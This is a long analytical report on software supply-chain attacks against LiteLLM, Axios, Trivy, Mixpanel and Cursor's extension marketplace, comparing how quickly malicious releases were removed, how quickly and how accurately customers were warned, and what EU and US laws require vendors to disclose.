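On August 11 and 12, security companies published datasets naming organizations whose data the attackers had collected in March. Some of these organizations had certainly known for months, but for a company that had missed the general warnings, the datasets may have been the first sign that the campaign had reached it. They were not a notice to the organizations' customers.

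### Does removal take hours and notice days or months?

Removal took between 1 hour 44 minutes and 2 hours 54 minutes in the three package attacks with known times. According to PyPI, the Telnyx package, which the same attackers poisoned three days after LiteLLM, was quarantined after 3 hours 42 minutes. The first report came after 1 hour 45 minutes, and the quarantine followed almost two hours later.

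That quarantine was automatic. PyPI gives extra weight to reports from a pool of trusted researchers, and enough of these reports can block a package without waiting for an administrator. An administrator had handled LiteLLM faster, perhaps because 13 people reported it. Automation saves time only after somebody has noticed the malware, and fewer people notice it in a less popular package.

Some removals took much longer. SOCRadar reports that poisoned images of the Trivy scanner were on Docker Hub for about ten hours, from 15:43 on March 22 until 01:40 the next morning. The attackers pushed them three days after the first poisoned release, when Trivy's developers were already dealing with the attack.

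Removing a popular compromised package even slightly sooner helps many people. PyPI counted 119,000 downloads over 152 minutes, or nearly 800 a minute. Martin's October figure of 49,000 downloads over 104 minutes is about 470 a minute, though both rates count downloads rather than machines.

LiteLLM, the maker of a poisoned package, warned its users within about a day in both attacks. Its message was simple because anyone who had installed certain versions was affected. Companies that had used a poisoned component took longer to warn their customers: two days for OpenAI in May, seven for Mercor, ten for OpenAI in April and around two months for Vercel. The statement that removal takes hours and notice takes days to months therefore holds for vendors downstream of the attack, but not for the maker of the poisoned package. In the Axios case, notice took roughly 80 times as long as removal.

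OpenAI took two days to notify customers in May, which shows that a downstream vendor can be quick. It may have been faster than in April because it had been through a similar incident a few weeks earlier, or because it had found signs of an intruder on specific computers. In April it had to reconstruct what a single build job had exposed.

The table probably understates the usual lag, because it can include only companies that eventually gave notice. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* describes OpenAI as one of many organizations affected by the Axios hack, yet few of the others have a date that could go in such a table. If a company has given no notice, its lag is still growing, which statisticians call a censored observation, and leaving it out makes the average look shorter.

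Mercor was the first company to officially confirm that the March campaign had led to a breach of its systems, according to *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026). As of April 1, the data company Databricks was still investigating. The drug company AstraZeneca had made no statement, although the extortion group Lapsus$ had already released data it said came from AstraZeneca.

The companies that did disclose breaches may have had little choice about when. Mercor confirmed its breach on the day TechCrunch reported Lapsus$'s claim to have robbed it. Vercel disclosed its breach on the day someone offered its purported data for $2 million, as Security Point Break's *Vercel Updates Platform, Scopes Possible Wider Impact of Attack* recounts. In these cases the lag may partly reflect how soon the criminals went public, though the timing doesn't prove that publicity forced either announcement,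 and Vercel said it had received no ransom demand. Hartman names ownCloud, which makes file-sharing software, as one of the few organizations that disclosed their exposure without an extortion claim. ownCloud announced that the Trivy attack had reached its build systems but had not compromised customer data.

### Mixpanel, where the supplier held the evidence

OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to study how people used the website for its API, which lets developers connect their software to OpenAI's models. An attacker got into Mixpanel's systems and exported a dataset with names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers. Nothing harmful passed from Mixpanel into OpenAI's systems, so this was a data leak rather than a supply-chain attack.

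OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) gives dates that OpenAI's later notices lack. Mixpanel became aware of the attacker on November 9 and told OpenAI that it was investigating. It shared the stolen dataset with OpenAI on November 25, and the next day OpenAI published its notice and was writing to the people affected. Of the 17 days between Mixpanel's discovery and OpenAI's notice, 16 passed before OpenAI had the data. A less direct source, All Things How's *OpenAI severs Mixpanel over breach that exposed API user data*, dates Mixpanel's detection of the attack to November 8, which would add a day.

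OpenAI could not have told individual people that their names were in the dataset until it had a copy. It could have given a general warning once it knew of Mixpanel's investigation, but it has not published when Mixpanel told it. A general warning would have helped somewhat, because the stolen details were useful mainly for writing convincing fraudulent emails, which people can watch for without knowing exactly what was stolen. But it might also have alarmed many people whose data was not involved.

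The fast notice referred to API users, but the dataset also included a limited number of ChatGPT users who had contacted the help center or logged in to the API website. OpenAI corrected the description 23 days later, on December 19. It said it had notified these users individually along with everyone else, so the mistake affected only the public notice. All Things How had meanwhile told its readers that ChatGPT web and mobile users were not affected.

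### Why notice takes longer than removal

A registry can quarantine a package without knowing who installed it. A vendor has to find out whether it installed the package, when the malware ran, what it could reach and whose data or keys were there. Each step can cause delay.

In March, LiteLLM shared two scripts that other developers had written for searching the logs of build jobs. By default, the scripts checked only jobs that started between 08:00 and 12:44 UTC, but PyPI did not quarantine the package until 13:11. Anyone who kept the default hours would have missed jobs that started in the last 27 minutes before the quarantine. The GitHub script also treated missing or unreadable logs as empty, so a company that had deleted its logs would have received the same result as one with no infected jobs.

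Attackers also delete evidence. In October, the intruder deleted, within minutes, the records of the jobs that had stolen the engineers' tokens and of the malicious release.

A vendor may not know that it uses LiteLLM, because the package can be installed as a transitive dependency. SOCRadar lists several popular frameworks that could bring it in, including DSPy, MLflow and CrewAI. The day after the attack, Willison passed on a count of the packages that depend on LiteLLM.

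A vendor that knows its dependencies can answer much faster. The May 11 attack also poisoned AI company Mistral's official Python package. LiteLLM could tell its users that it was not affected, because it sends requests to Mistral directly and does not use the package.

Before its April notice, OpenAI investigated the signing job and prepared newly signed versions of its apps so that users would have something to install. This work could easily have filled ten days, but outsiders can't tell how much of that time it took without knowing when OpenAI discovered the compromise.

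LiteLLM's handling of the October attack supports warning customers before such work is complete. Its users learned within hours what to do, and the errors in the early account did not change that advice. Early warning is harder for a vendor that doesn't yet know whether it has anything to report. If every company that might have downloaded Axios had warned its customers that day, people would soon have stopped reading the warnings.

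**Legal review.** Lawyers have to decide whether the law requires a notice, who must receive it and what the company can admit in it. Legal deadlines can speed this up, but they also make companies careful about when they say they "became aware" of a breach. OpenAI did not mention legal review in any of its three notices, so any estimate of how much the review added to the lag would be a guess.

Much of the delay in the Vercel case arose at Context.ai, which did not recognize until April that tokens it held had been stolen. Before then, Vercel had little chance of warning its customers about the theft.

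The delay matters most when attackers have stolen credentials that work immediately. Hartman cites research by Wiz showing that the March attackers tested which stolen keys were valid, then began exploring the victims' cloud accounts within 24 hours. A notice after seven days is too late to prevent this, though it can still stop later buyers from using the same keys. A stolen signing key leaves more time, because the thief still has to get people to install forged software.

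Removing a package does not stop malware that is already running. The last entry in SOCRadar's data is from 20:09 UTC on March 24, almost seven hours after PyPI quarantined LiteLLM. SOCRadar takes this as a sign that infected machines were still sending data.

### What the population figures measure

Statistics on larger numbers of breaches mostly cover the time before a customer is warned. In its annual *M-Trends* report, Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, measures dwell time, the number of days an attacker spends in a victim's systems before being detected. The median was 11 days in the 2025 edition, which covers investigations from 2024. It was 10 days when victims found the attacker themselves and 26 when an outside party, such as the police or a security company, told them.

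LiteLLM's October intruder was inside for a little under 11 days before the company noticed, which is close to this median. The intrusion that led to Vercel lasted far longer. But the median covers only cases Mandiant investigated, so it leaves out victims that never noticed an attacker and many that could not afford such an investigation. It also measures only the time until detection, when the customer still doesn't know about the breach.

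The 2025 edition of IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* gives much larger numbers, with an average of 241 days to identify and contain a breach and 267 days for breaches that began with a supply-chain compromise. The gap is partly due to IBM's method. IBM reports a mean, which a few very long cases can raise, and includes containment time. Its figures come from interviews at about 600 breached organizations, and it leaves the very largest breaches out of the average. An organization like OpenAI in April, which had an exposed key but no confirmed data theft, would not be in the sample.

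*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm and colleagues, 2020), the best-known study of how long malicious packages survive, examined 174 packages from real attacks and found that they were available for an average of 209 days before anyone publicly reported them. The malicious releases of LiteLLM and Axios lasted only a few hours, but many of the 174 were fakes with names similar to those of popular packages, and a fake with few users can go unnoticed for a long time. According to PyPI, most malware on its site still arrives as new packages, among the 700 to 800 projects created there every day. The study also predates much of today's automated scanning, and it could not include packages that nobody had discovered.

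Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* shows how often third parties are involved in breaches, but not how long customers waited to hear of them. The 2025 edition reports a different delay, the median of 94 days that organizations took to deal with leaked secrets found in GitHub repositories. LiteLLM's master key had been exposed for 136 days when the attacker used it on October 10, although the company had noticed the leak at the time and marked the key for revocation.

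## Who warns the customer, and what the warning says

How soon a customer can act also depends on who sends the warning and whether it contains enough detail to act on. The supplier usually has the best information but often cannot contact the people who need it.

### Whom each channel reaches

A vendor's notice can be the most precise warning, because the vendor has the logs and the download records. The vendor can also email its customers, but the email usually goes to whoever manages the account, who may not know which developer installed what. An open-source project such as LiteLLM can post warnings on its website, but it has no email addresses for people who installed its package from PyPI.

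Registries and scanners can send alerts automatically. A scanner compares a company's installed packages with a list of known malicious releases, so the company doesn't have to learn of them from the news. It misses packages that the company has no record of, and malware that attackers distributed outside the registry.

Independent researchers often find a problem before the company responsible for it does. In October 2025 the team behind Open VSX, a public registry of editor extensions, learned from a Wiz report that developers had accidentally exposed their publishing tokens, according to *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (Eclipse Foundation, 2025). Researchers publish the technical details that defenders need, but their readers are mostly other specialists. On the day of the March attack on LiteLLM, an Oracle engineer forwarded the warning to a public mailing list about open-source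 security. *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* (Coopersmith, 2026) went out more than eleven hours after the first malicious upload. Subscribers who first heard of the attack there were too late to avoid the package, but they could still replace their keys.

News reports reach the most people but leave out the most detail. On October 30, 2026, the prediction market Polymarket posted on X that a malicious version of Claude Code in Cursor's marketplace might affect up to 5,000 users. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cursor finds a trojanized Claude Code extension exposing up to 5,000 users* (2026) republished the post, which gave no version number and no way to check whether a machine was affected.

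Criminals' posts reach journalists and possible buyers, but rarely the people whose data is for sale. Such a post may push a vendor to disclose a breach, as perhaps happened at Mercor and Vercel. Lawsuits, like those against Mercor, usually follow public news of a breach and come too late to help anyone replace a stolen key. But a court can order a company to hand over records, including dates that it left out of its notice.

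### The Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

The incident behind Polymarket's post involved Anthropic, which publishes an extension that runs Claude Code inside a code editor, and Cursor, an editor company whose marketplace serves extensions from Open VSX. On October 29, 2026, an attacker put altered copies of Anthropic's extension in the cache that Cursor's marketplace uses to deliver extensions. Open VSX itself never had the malware, so anyone who checked there would have found only the genuine extension.

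In *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, an advisory from the Mac security company Phorion, Hall (2026) explains that the malware ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. The malware added the attacker's SSH key to the computer's authorized keys, sent the attacker details of the machine, and installed scripts that kept trying to connect to the attacker's server. Uninstalling the extension did not remove the scripts.

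Cursor published a warning, *Security notice*, and Socket followed with *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026). Two weeks later, Cursor published a fuller account, *An update on our recent security incident*.

| Pacific Time | Event |
|---|---|
| October 29, about 02:27 | The altered extension becomes available |
| About 13:35 | Cursor removes it, after roughly 11 hours |
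| October 29 or 30 | Cursor publishes its notice |
| October 30, 02:26 | Socket publishes its alert |
| October 30, 05:52 | Polymarket posts on X |
| October 30, 11:30 | Cursor adds a second malicious version to its notice |
| October 30, time unknown | Phorion publishes Hall's advisory, and Cursor starts contacting affected users and team administrators |
| November 1 | Cursor blocks the last activity it has seen from the attacker |
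| November 13 | Cursor publishes its fuller account |

The notice is dated October 29, but Cursor's later account gives both October 29 and October 30. Both could be right if the notice was published in the evening in California, when it was already October 30 in UTC.

It is unclear who found the malware first. Cursor wrote that it had identified the malicious version and immediately removed it, while Hall credits the discovery to Phorion. Cursor and Phorion may have found it independently, or one may have told the other.

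It is also unclear when Anthropic found out. Cursor says it contacted affected users, team administrators and the services that had issued stolen credentials, but does not mention telling Anthropic about the extension. Hall reports that version 2.1.313 was also gone from npm and the VS Code marketplace, and attributes this to Cursor. But Cursor cannot normally withdraw another company's releases from other stores. If the versions did disappear, Anthropic or the operators of those stores had probably heard of the problem by October 30.

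Cursor was the right company to warn users, because it ran the marketplace and could find out who had requested the altered copies. Anthropic knew its own customers, but presumably not which of them had used Cursor's marketplace. It could help most by confirming which copies were genuine, since many developers would look for news under the name on the extension. Hall's title added to the confusion by calling the incident a compromise of the "official" extension. According to Cursor, Anthropic had not published the malicious copies and the attacker had not used any flaw in its product. Someone who had installed the extension from Microsoft's marketplace could have read the title and started cleaning up an unaffected machine.

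The October notice also left out a second group of people. Cursor said on November 13 that the attack began at Fireworks, a company it used to train and run models. Fireworks exposed an access key Cursor had issued it, and the attacker used the key to copy records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025. Some of the records still contained credentials. Starting with those, the attacker got into some of Cursor's internal tools and eventually obtained a credential for the marketplace cache.

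Among users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, fewer than 0.05% had session records exposed, and fewer than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed. These people may never have installed the Claude Code extension, so the October notice gave them no reason to check anything. Cursor had contacted all of them by November 13, but it did not publish when it contacted each group. In its account, Cursor first describes its monitoring detecting the intruder, then the malicious extension appearing. If events happened in that order, Cursor knew about the intruder before the first user downloaded the malware, though perhaps only shortly before.

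Cursor told users that if they had received no notification, their data was not in the stolen records. That holds only if Cursor's search was complete and every message arrived. For stolen credentials, Cursor sent team administrators a list of the specific keys to replace and asked the services that had issued the keys to revoke them. This was more dependable because a key revoked by its issuer stops working even if the customer misses the email.

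### Warnings that attackers blocked or suppliers got wrong

The LiteLLM attackers used a maintainer's account to close the public report in March, and the Axios attackers used one to delete reports a week later. Whoever takes over a maintainer's account also controls the page where users expect to find a warning. Coopersmith's email linked to two GitHub reports on LiteLLM and copied the essential text to a mailing list the attackers did not control. A project can prepare by telling its users in advance where else it will post warnings, and by giving that second place a separate login.

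Honest warnings can also contain mistakes. Cursor's first notice listed only version 2.1.313 of the extension. The revised notice, available in Japanese as Cursor's *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, added version 2.1.312 nearly 22 hours after Cursor removed the malware. Until then, someone with 2.1.312 could have read the notice and concluded that it did not apply to them.

The first notice also gave wrong file hashes. Companies use file hashes to search all their computers for a malicious file at once. The revised notice lists four files, one for Windows and one for macOS in each of the two versions. A search based on the original hashes would have found only one of the four. The hash that Cursor first gave for the Windows copy of 2.1.313 belonged to 2.1.312, and the original macOS hash is not in the revised list.

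The revision also removed the figure of 5,000 users and the promise to contact them, although the note at the bottom mentions only updated indicators and clarified versions. By November 1, Bot Mutiny's *Cursor* (2026) was attributing the figure to the news site BleepingComputer and telling readers that Cursor's notice gave no number. This was true only of the revised notice, and Cursor repeated the figure on November 13.

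LiteLLM left the inaccurate updates in place when it corrected its October errors and added a dated correction, so anyone who had relied on the earlier text could see that it was no longer reliable. A hurried reader might still copy an outdated statement, which Cursor's method of replacing the text prevents. A supplier could get both benefits by putting the corrected facts at the top and listing the changes below. For Cursor's customers, the most important entry would have been that the old hashes were wrong and they needed to search again.

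### What a usable notice contains

A customer who receives a warning needs specific information to find out whether the malicious software reached its systems and, if it did, to end the attacker's access. The table compares Cursor's first notice with the one OpenAI published in April after the Axios attack.

| What the customer needs | Why | Cursor, October 29 | OpenAI, April 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
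| Affected versions and where they came from | To find copies | One of the two versions, and the marketplace | Earliest version of each Mac app with the new certificate |
| Time window, with time zone | To narrow the search of logs | About 02:27 to 13:35 Pacific Time | No times for when the malware ran or the signing key arrived |
| A way to check | To learn whether the malware ran | Commands for macOS and Windows | Comparison of the app's version number with the list |
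| What to remove and replace | To end the attacker's access | Clean-up scripts, and advice to replace every credential the machine could reach | The app, by May 8 |
| What is still unknown | To decide how cautious to be | A warning that the attacker might have taken credentials later, but nothing about the stolen session records | No details of which logs OpenAI had searched |

Cursor published its notice within about a day of the attack and gave people more usable information than OpenAI did after ten days. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because its Mac users had no malware to look for and only needed to install an update. OpenAI's omissions mattered more to companies that wanted to judge its conclusions for themselves.

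The check is the hardest part of a warning to get right. Cursor's commands search for the label on the attacker's SSH key and print "machine not impacted" if they don't find it. The test can't establish that, because the malware might have run and sent the machine's details without adding the key, or an intruder might have changed the label afterward. Hall advises searching for the key's fingerprint. Cursor could have kept its simple test and printed only that it had found no key with that label.

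Cursor also reassured users that on most computers the attacker could not have logged in, because the malware lacked the administrator rights to turn on the SSH service. The malware did fail to turn on SSH on most Macs, partly because of a programming mistake, but Hall's analysis shows that the backdoor could work on Macs whose owners had already turned on SSH for remote access. Although its reassurance was wrong for these owners, Cursor still gave them the right advice by telling everyone with the malicious extension to clean up and replace their credentials.

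A company can state what it doesn't know in a few words. In March, LiteLLM reported an ordinary flaw that could write customers' API keys into logs in plain text, and it gave the duration as "Unknown". Customers could tell from this that checking only the most recent logs was not enough.

### The argument for immediate notice

The case for warning people about a malicious release at once, before the investigation is complete, has five premises:

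1. By the time a supplier discovers a malicious release, it is probably running on the machines of people who do not know about it.
2. Taking the release out of the store does not remove the malware from those machines or cancel stolen credentials.
3. In most cases, only the owners of the machines and credentials can do that.
4. The owners cannot start until someone warns them, and meanwhile the attacker can use what the malware collected.
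5. The attacker already knows about the release, so a public warning gives away little.

If these premises hold, the supplier should publish a warning as soon as it knows which release is malicious, and add details as it learns more. Attackers can start testing stolen keys within hours, as they did in October, so waiting even half a day can be too long.

Suppliers can do some of the owners' work. Cursor got the attacker's hosting provider to take the server offline, which cut off the backdoor even on machines whose owners never saw the notice. But the SSH key and the scripts stayed on those machines, so the owners still needed a warning.

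A notice can alert the attacker, who may delete evidence or hurry to use other stolen credentials. This is a serious concern while investigators are quietly watching an intruder, but much less of one once the supplier withdraws the malicious release, because the attacker can see that too. The supplier may still reasonably withhold how the attacker got in until it has closed that route. Cursor saw activity from the attacker as late as November 1, so it had some reason not to describe the theft of the session records on October 29. It could still have privately told the people whose keys were in those records to replace them.

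Early facts are unreliable, so a supplier that is unsure who is affected should start with a broad description and narrow it later. Omitting an affected version, as Cursor did, can lead someone who is infected to believe they are safe. Someone who is warned but turns out to be unaffected usually has to do a check and perhaps change a password. On October 29, Cursor could have warned everyone who had installed or updated the Claude Code extension that day, whatever the version.

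Some object to broad warnings because people already receive too many. If each check takes a time *c* and a share *p* of the recipients are affected, recipients spend a total of *c*/*p* on average to find each affected machine. If one recipient in 200 is affected, a two-minute check takes 400 minutes per infected machine found, or less than seven hours spread over 200 people. That is a small burden compared with leaving a backdoor on a developer's computer. A four-hour check takes 800 hours per infected machine found, and many recipients will not bother to do it.

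A supplier can reduce this burden by making the check quicker or by writing only to people who are likely to be affected, and Cursor did both. The calculation leaves out that needless warnings make later ones less effective. This effect is harder to measure, and it is a stronger reason against sending notices when a vendor only might have installed a poisoned package.

### Ordinary flaws and LiteLLM's Private Registry

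The fifth premise doesn't hold for an ordinary flaw. Attackers may not have exploited the flaw yet, and a public fix helps them find it because they can compare the old code with the new. Customers need the fix before the explanation, so suppliers often release a corrected version first and describe the flaw afterward, as LiteLLM did this year with a weakness in how its gateway checked API keys. But LiteLLM's source code is public, so attackers can study a fix from the day it comes out.

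LiteLLM argues that AI agents have made public patches much more dangerous, since a patch can now give attackers an "immediate blueprint" before users have had time to upgrade. After the October attack, it introduced the LiteLLM Private Registry. Organizations with access receive fixes for the most severe flaws before LiteLLM publishes the patch and the security advisory. LiteLLM has promised to make every security fix public eventually.

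The security company Trail of Bits had reviewed LiteLLM's code as part of a program it runs with OpenAI. LiteLLM announced that it would release the resulting fixes over three to four weeks, and that fixes for the most severe flaws would go to the private registry first, under embargo.

LiteLLM's summaries of these announcements describe the recipients only as "organizations" and "teams". The most important question about the scheme is who qualifies. LiteLLM already sells a private enterprise release. If access to the registry also requires a paid contract, a small company using the free version will run software with a severe flaw while paying customers have the fix.

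That company is worse off than under the old system only if an attacker learns of the flaw during the embargo, because it has then lost time in which it could have upgraded. Otherwise, the recipients are safer and everyone else, including the company, is in the same position on publication day as they would have been without the registry. The company still has to upgrade before attackers use the patch to exploit the flaw.

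An attacker could learn of the flaw from the registry, because every recipient can compare the corrected software with the public version, and so can anyone who has broken into a recipient's systems. Admitting more organizations to the registry protects more of them directly but makes a leak more likely.

Attackers could also find the flaw on their own, and LiteLLM had given them a reason to look by announcing that fixes for severe flaws were coming. Independent researchers had already reported some of the problems that the Trail of Bits work covered, and Trail of Bits found the rest. LiteLLM's point about AI agents also applies here, because an agent that can quickly work out a flaw from its patch may also be able to find it in public code without the patch.

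The embargo is therefore easiest to defend if it is short, has a fixed end date and stops at the first sign of a leak or an attack. While it lasts, LiteLLM could also give everyone else advice that doesn't reveal the flaw, such as keeping the gateway off the public internet until a certain date.

None of this justifies secrecy about a malicious release such as 1.107.0, because its author already knew how the attack worked. A malicious release could even go undetected for longer in a private registry than in a public one. Callum McMahon and Lidor Machluf, who raised the alarm about LiteLLM in March and October, both worked for other companies and found the malware in public releases. If only selected organizations could download a fix, far fewer outsiders could notice malware in it.

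## When the law requires a vendor to tell its customers

In the European Union and the United States, the law may require a vendor to report an attack that breaches personal data, makes a product insecure, or does enough damage to matter to investors. One attack can meet all three conditions or none, and a required report does not always have to go to the vendor's customers.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data and the Cyber Resilience Act covers products. In the United States, each state has its own law on breaches of personal data, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets the rule for disclosure to investors.

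| Event | Law | Who receives the report | Time limit | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of personal data | GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | The regulator, and the people concerned if the risk to them is high | 72 hours for the regulator, "without undue delay" for people | The company becomes aware of the breach |
| Breach of personal data | California Civil Code, section 1798.82 | The residents concerned, and the attorney general if there are more than 500 | 30 days for residents, then up to 15 more for the attorney general | The company discovers the breach or hears of it |
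| Product made insecure | Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Authorities and users | 24 hours for a first warning to authorities, no fixed limit for users | The company becomes aware of the incident |
| Investors materially affected | SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | The public | Four business days | The company decides that the incident is material |

### What counts as being aware

None of these deadlines is counted from the attack itself. Under guidance from the European Data Protection Board, a company is aware of a breach once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. The European Commission's July 2026 guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act applies the same reasoning to products, according to Star's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. A company may make an initial assessment before it is considered aware. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026)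 notes that the guidance is not binding, but that the authorities who enforce the Act will probably follow it.

A company that does not investigate a possible breach may therefore never trigger the deadline for telling its customers. Suppose two makers of contract assistants read about the poisoned Trivy scanner. One checks its pipeline that afternoon, finds that an attacker copied contracts, and now has to tell its law-firm customers. The other never checks, so it misses no deadline because it never becomes certain that a breach occurred.

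European law reduces this advantage. The GDPR separately requires companies to secure personal data, and its recitals (the explanatory notes before the articles) call for checking whether a company had the means to establish immediately that a breach had occurred. A regulator can therefore fine the second company for being unable to notice the theft, but only after learning of it in some other way, for instance when criminals offer the contracts for sale.

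It is also hard to prove when a company became aware. According to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an unofficial guide from cyberresilienceact.eu, the EU's reporting platform for products does not record that time, so companies have to keep their own evidence. OpenAI has not published when it discovered either of its 2026 exposures, so outsiders could not tell whether it had met such a deadline.

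### Personal data in Europe and California

The GDPR distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A law firm that uploads contracts to the assistant is normally the controller, and the assistant's maker is its processor.

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a processor must notify the controller "without undue delay" after becoming aware of a breach, however small the risk. The article sets no deadline in hours for this step. The controller then has 72 hours, where feasible, to report to the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It can send the details in stages. Under Article 34, the controller must also tell the people concerned if the risk to them is high, unless encryption makes the stolen data unreadable or the controller has since removed the high risk. If contacting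 everyone would take disproportionate effort, the controller can make a public announcement instead.

The maker of the contract assistant therefore has to warn the law firm, and the firm has to warn the people whose salaries appear in the contracts. The firm's 72 hours normally begin when the vendor informs it, so they do not limit how long the vendor spends investigating. If the theft happened at the vendor's hosting company, the host first has to notify the vendor without "undue delay."

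After the Mixpanel leak, the start of any duty OpenAI had under the GDPR depended on the wording of Mixpanel's first message. If that message made it reasonably certain that OpenAI's data was involved, the duty began then. If it mentioned only an investigation, OpenAI could argue that its 72 hours began when it received the stolen dataset, a day before it published its notice.

Since January 1, 2026, California has required businesses to notify affected residents within 30 calendar days of discovering a breach or hearing of it. A business may take longer if the police need the delay, or if it needs time to determine the scope of the breach and restore its systems. The second exception is broad, because most vendors take a long time to determine the scope. A business that only stores the data for someone else must notify the owner immediately after discovering the breach.

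California's law also covers fewer kinds of data than the GDPR. It applies when someone acquires unencrypted information such as a name together with a Social Security number, or an email address together with its password. The Mixpanel dataset held names, email addresses and approximate locations, which are personal data under the GDPR but probably would not have required notification under California's law.

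Neither law treats exposure alone as a breach. If a poisoned scanner could have read the assistant's database password but nobody used the password to reach the contracts, the vendor may have no duty under either law to tell anyone, although its customers would want to know.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to covering such exposures. It regulates "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of it applies from December 11, 2027, but the reporting duties took effect on September 11, 2026, as planned, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). On September 3, Brombach (2026) noted in *CRA Reporting* that the platform for filing reports was not yet available. It was running by September 14, when Markovic (2026) reported its launch in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting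 Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*.

Article 14, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024), requires manufacturers to report two kinds of event. One is a vulnerability in their product that attackers are exploiting. The other, which matters more for poisoned software, is a severe incident. An incident is severe if it meets either of two tests:

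- It harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions.
- It has led, or could lead, to malicious code in the product or in a user's systems.

The recitals give the example of an attacker who inserts malicious code into the channel a manufacturer uses to release security updates, as happened in the attack on SolarWinds.

The manufacturer reports a severe incident in three stages:

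1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware, it sends an early warning that includes whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act.
2. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it adds a first assessment, the measures it has taken and those that users can take.
3. Within a month of the second report, it describes the incident in detail, with the likely cause.

The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. All reports go to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT). The CSIRT normally passes them on at once to its counterparts wherever the product is available. It can hold them back in exceptional circumstances, for instance if sharing the details early would create a security risk.

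The manufacturer must separately inform the affected users and, where appropriate, all users, and tell them how to protect themselves. Article 14 sets no deadline in hours for this, but if the manufacturer does not inform users "in a timely manner", the CSIRT may do so itself. The 24-hour warning goes only to the authorities, although Brombach describes the duty as publishing "a public report". A government office can therefore learn of a compromised update days before the people running it, even if the manufacturer meets every fixed deadline.

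The Act covers software that runs on the user's side. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that an app installed on a phone is a product, but a web application used only through a browser is not, unless it supports a product's functions. ChatGPT's Mac app is therefore covered. The contract assistant is not covered if the law firms open it in a browser, but it would be if its maker also offered a desktop version. Larger cloud services may have similar duties under NIS2, an EU directive on the security of important services.

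The reporting duty applies to products already on the market, according to Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), and Addleshaw Goddard adds that it continues after the manufacturer stops supporting them. But a manufacturer whose product contains a flawed component has to report the flaw only if attackers have exploited it in that product.

Fines for breaking Article 14 can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities cannot fine small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline, which is sensible because a company with a dozen employees may have nobody on duty when the 24 hours begin.

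**Open-source projects.** Under the Act, a company that supplies open-source software commercially is a manufacturer. A volunteer who publishes a library without earning money from it has no reporting duty, and neither does PyPI for merely hosting it. Stewards are organizations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use. They must report to the extent that they take part in development, or if a severe incident affects the systems they provide for development.

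Official descriptions differ on when the stewards' duty starts. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) reads as though it began in September along with the manufacturers' duty. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* mentions stewards only with the words "once applicable". The text of the Act supports a later start. Article 14 applies early, but the stewards' duties are in Article 24, which applies from December 2027 along with most of the Act.

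The reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot see who has filed one or how quickly. The attacks on LiteLLM and on Cursor's marketplace both came within seven weeks of the starting date, and both companies warned users within about a day. LiteLLM had been just as fast in March, when no such duty applied, so the quick warnings can't be credited to the Act.

### Investors, critical infrastructure and contracts

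A public company in the United States must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. According to the SEC's guide to the rule, the deadline runs from that decision, not from the discovery of the incident. The company must decide without unreasonable delay. Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure* lists examples of what the SEC considers unreasonable, such as postponing the committee meeting at which the decision is due, or rewriting internal procedures to gain time. If the attorney general finds a substantial risk to national security or public safety, the company can wait longer, in extreme cases up to 120 days.

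These filings don't help customers much. The company has to describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its effect on the business, but it can leave out technical details that would hamper its response. A law firm might learn from a filing that its vendor had been attacked, but not which key to replace. And the theft of one small customer's contracts could be disastrous for that customer but not matter to the shareholders of a very large vendor.

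In April 2026, five financial trade associations asked the SEC to rescind the rule or narrow it considerably, according to freewritings.law's summary of SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026).

Another US law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), will require covered organizations to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing they occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. It would not by itself require a vendor to tell its customers anything. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the final rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still pending on November 10. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

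A contract can require a vendor to disclose more than any of these laws do. The GDPR already requires a contract in which the processor agrees to help the controller with its notifications. The law firm could add a clause requiring the vendor to report, within 24 hours, any malware it finds on a system that holds credentials for the firm's data, even if nobody yet knows whether the attacker used them. That clause would cover the exposed database password that the data-protection laws leave out. The firm could also require the vendor to demand the same of its own suppliers. This will not work with the volunteers who maintain free packages, because they usually have no contract with anyone and their licenses disclaim liability.

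### Three cases under the current rules

The first two cases below happened before September 2026, so the Cyber Resilience Act did not apply to them. The table treats them as if they had happened afterward.

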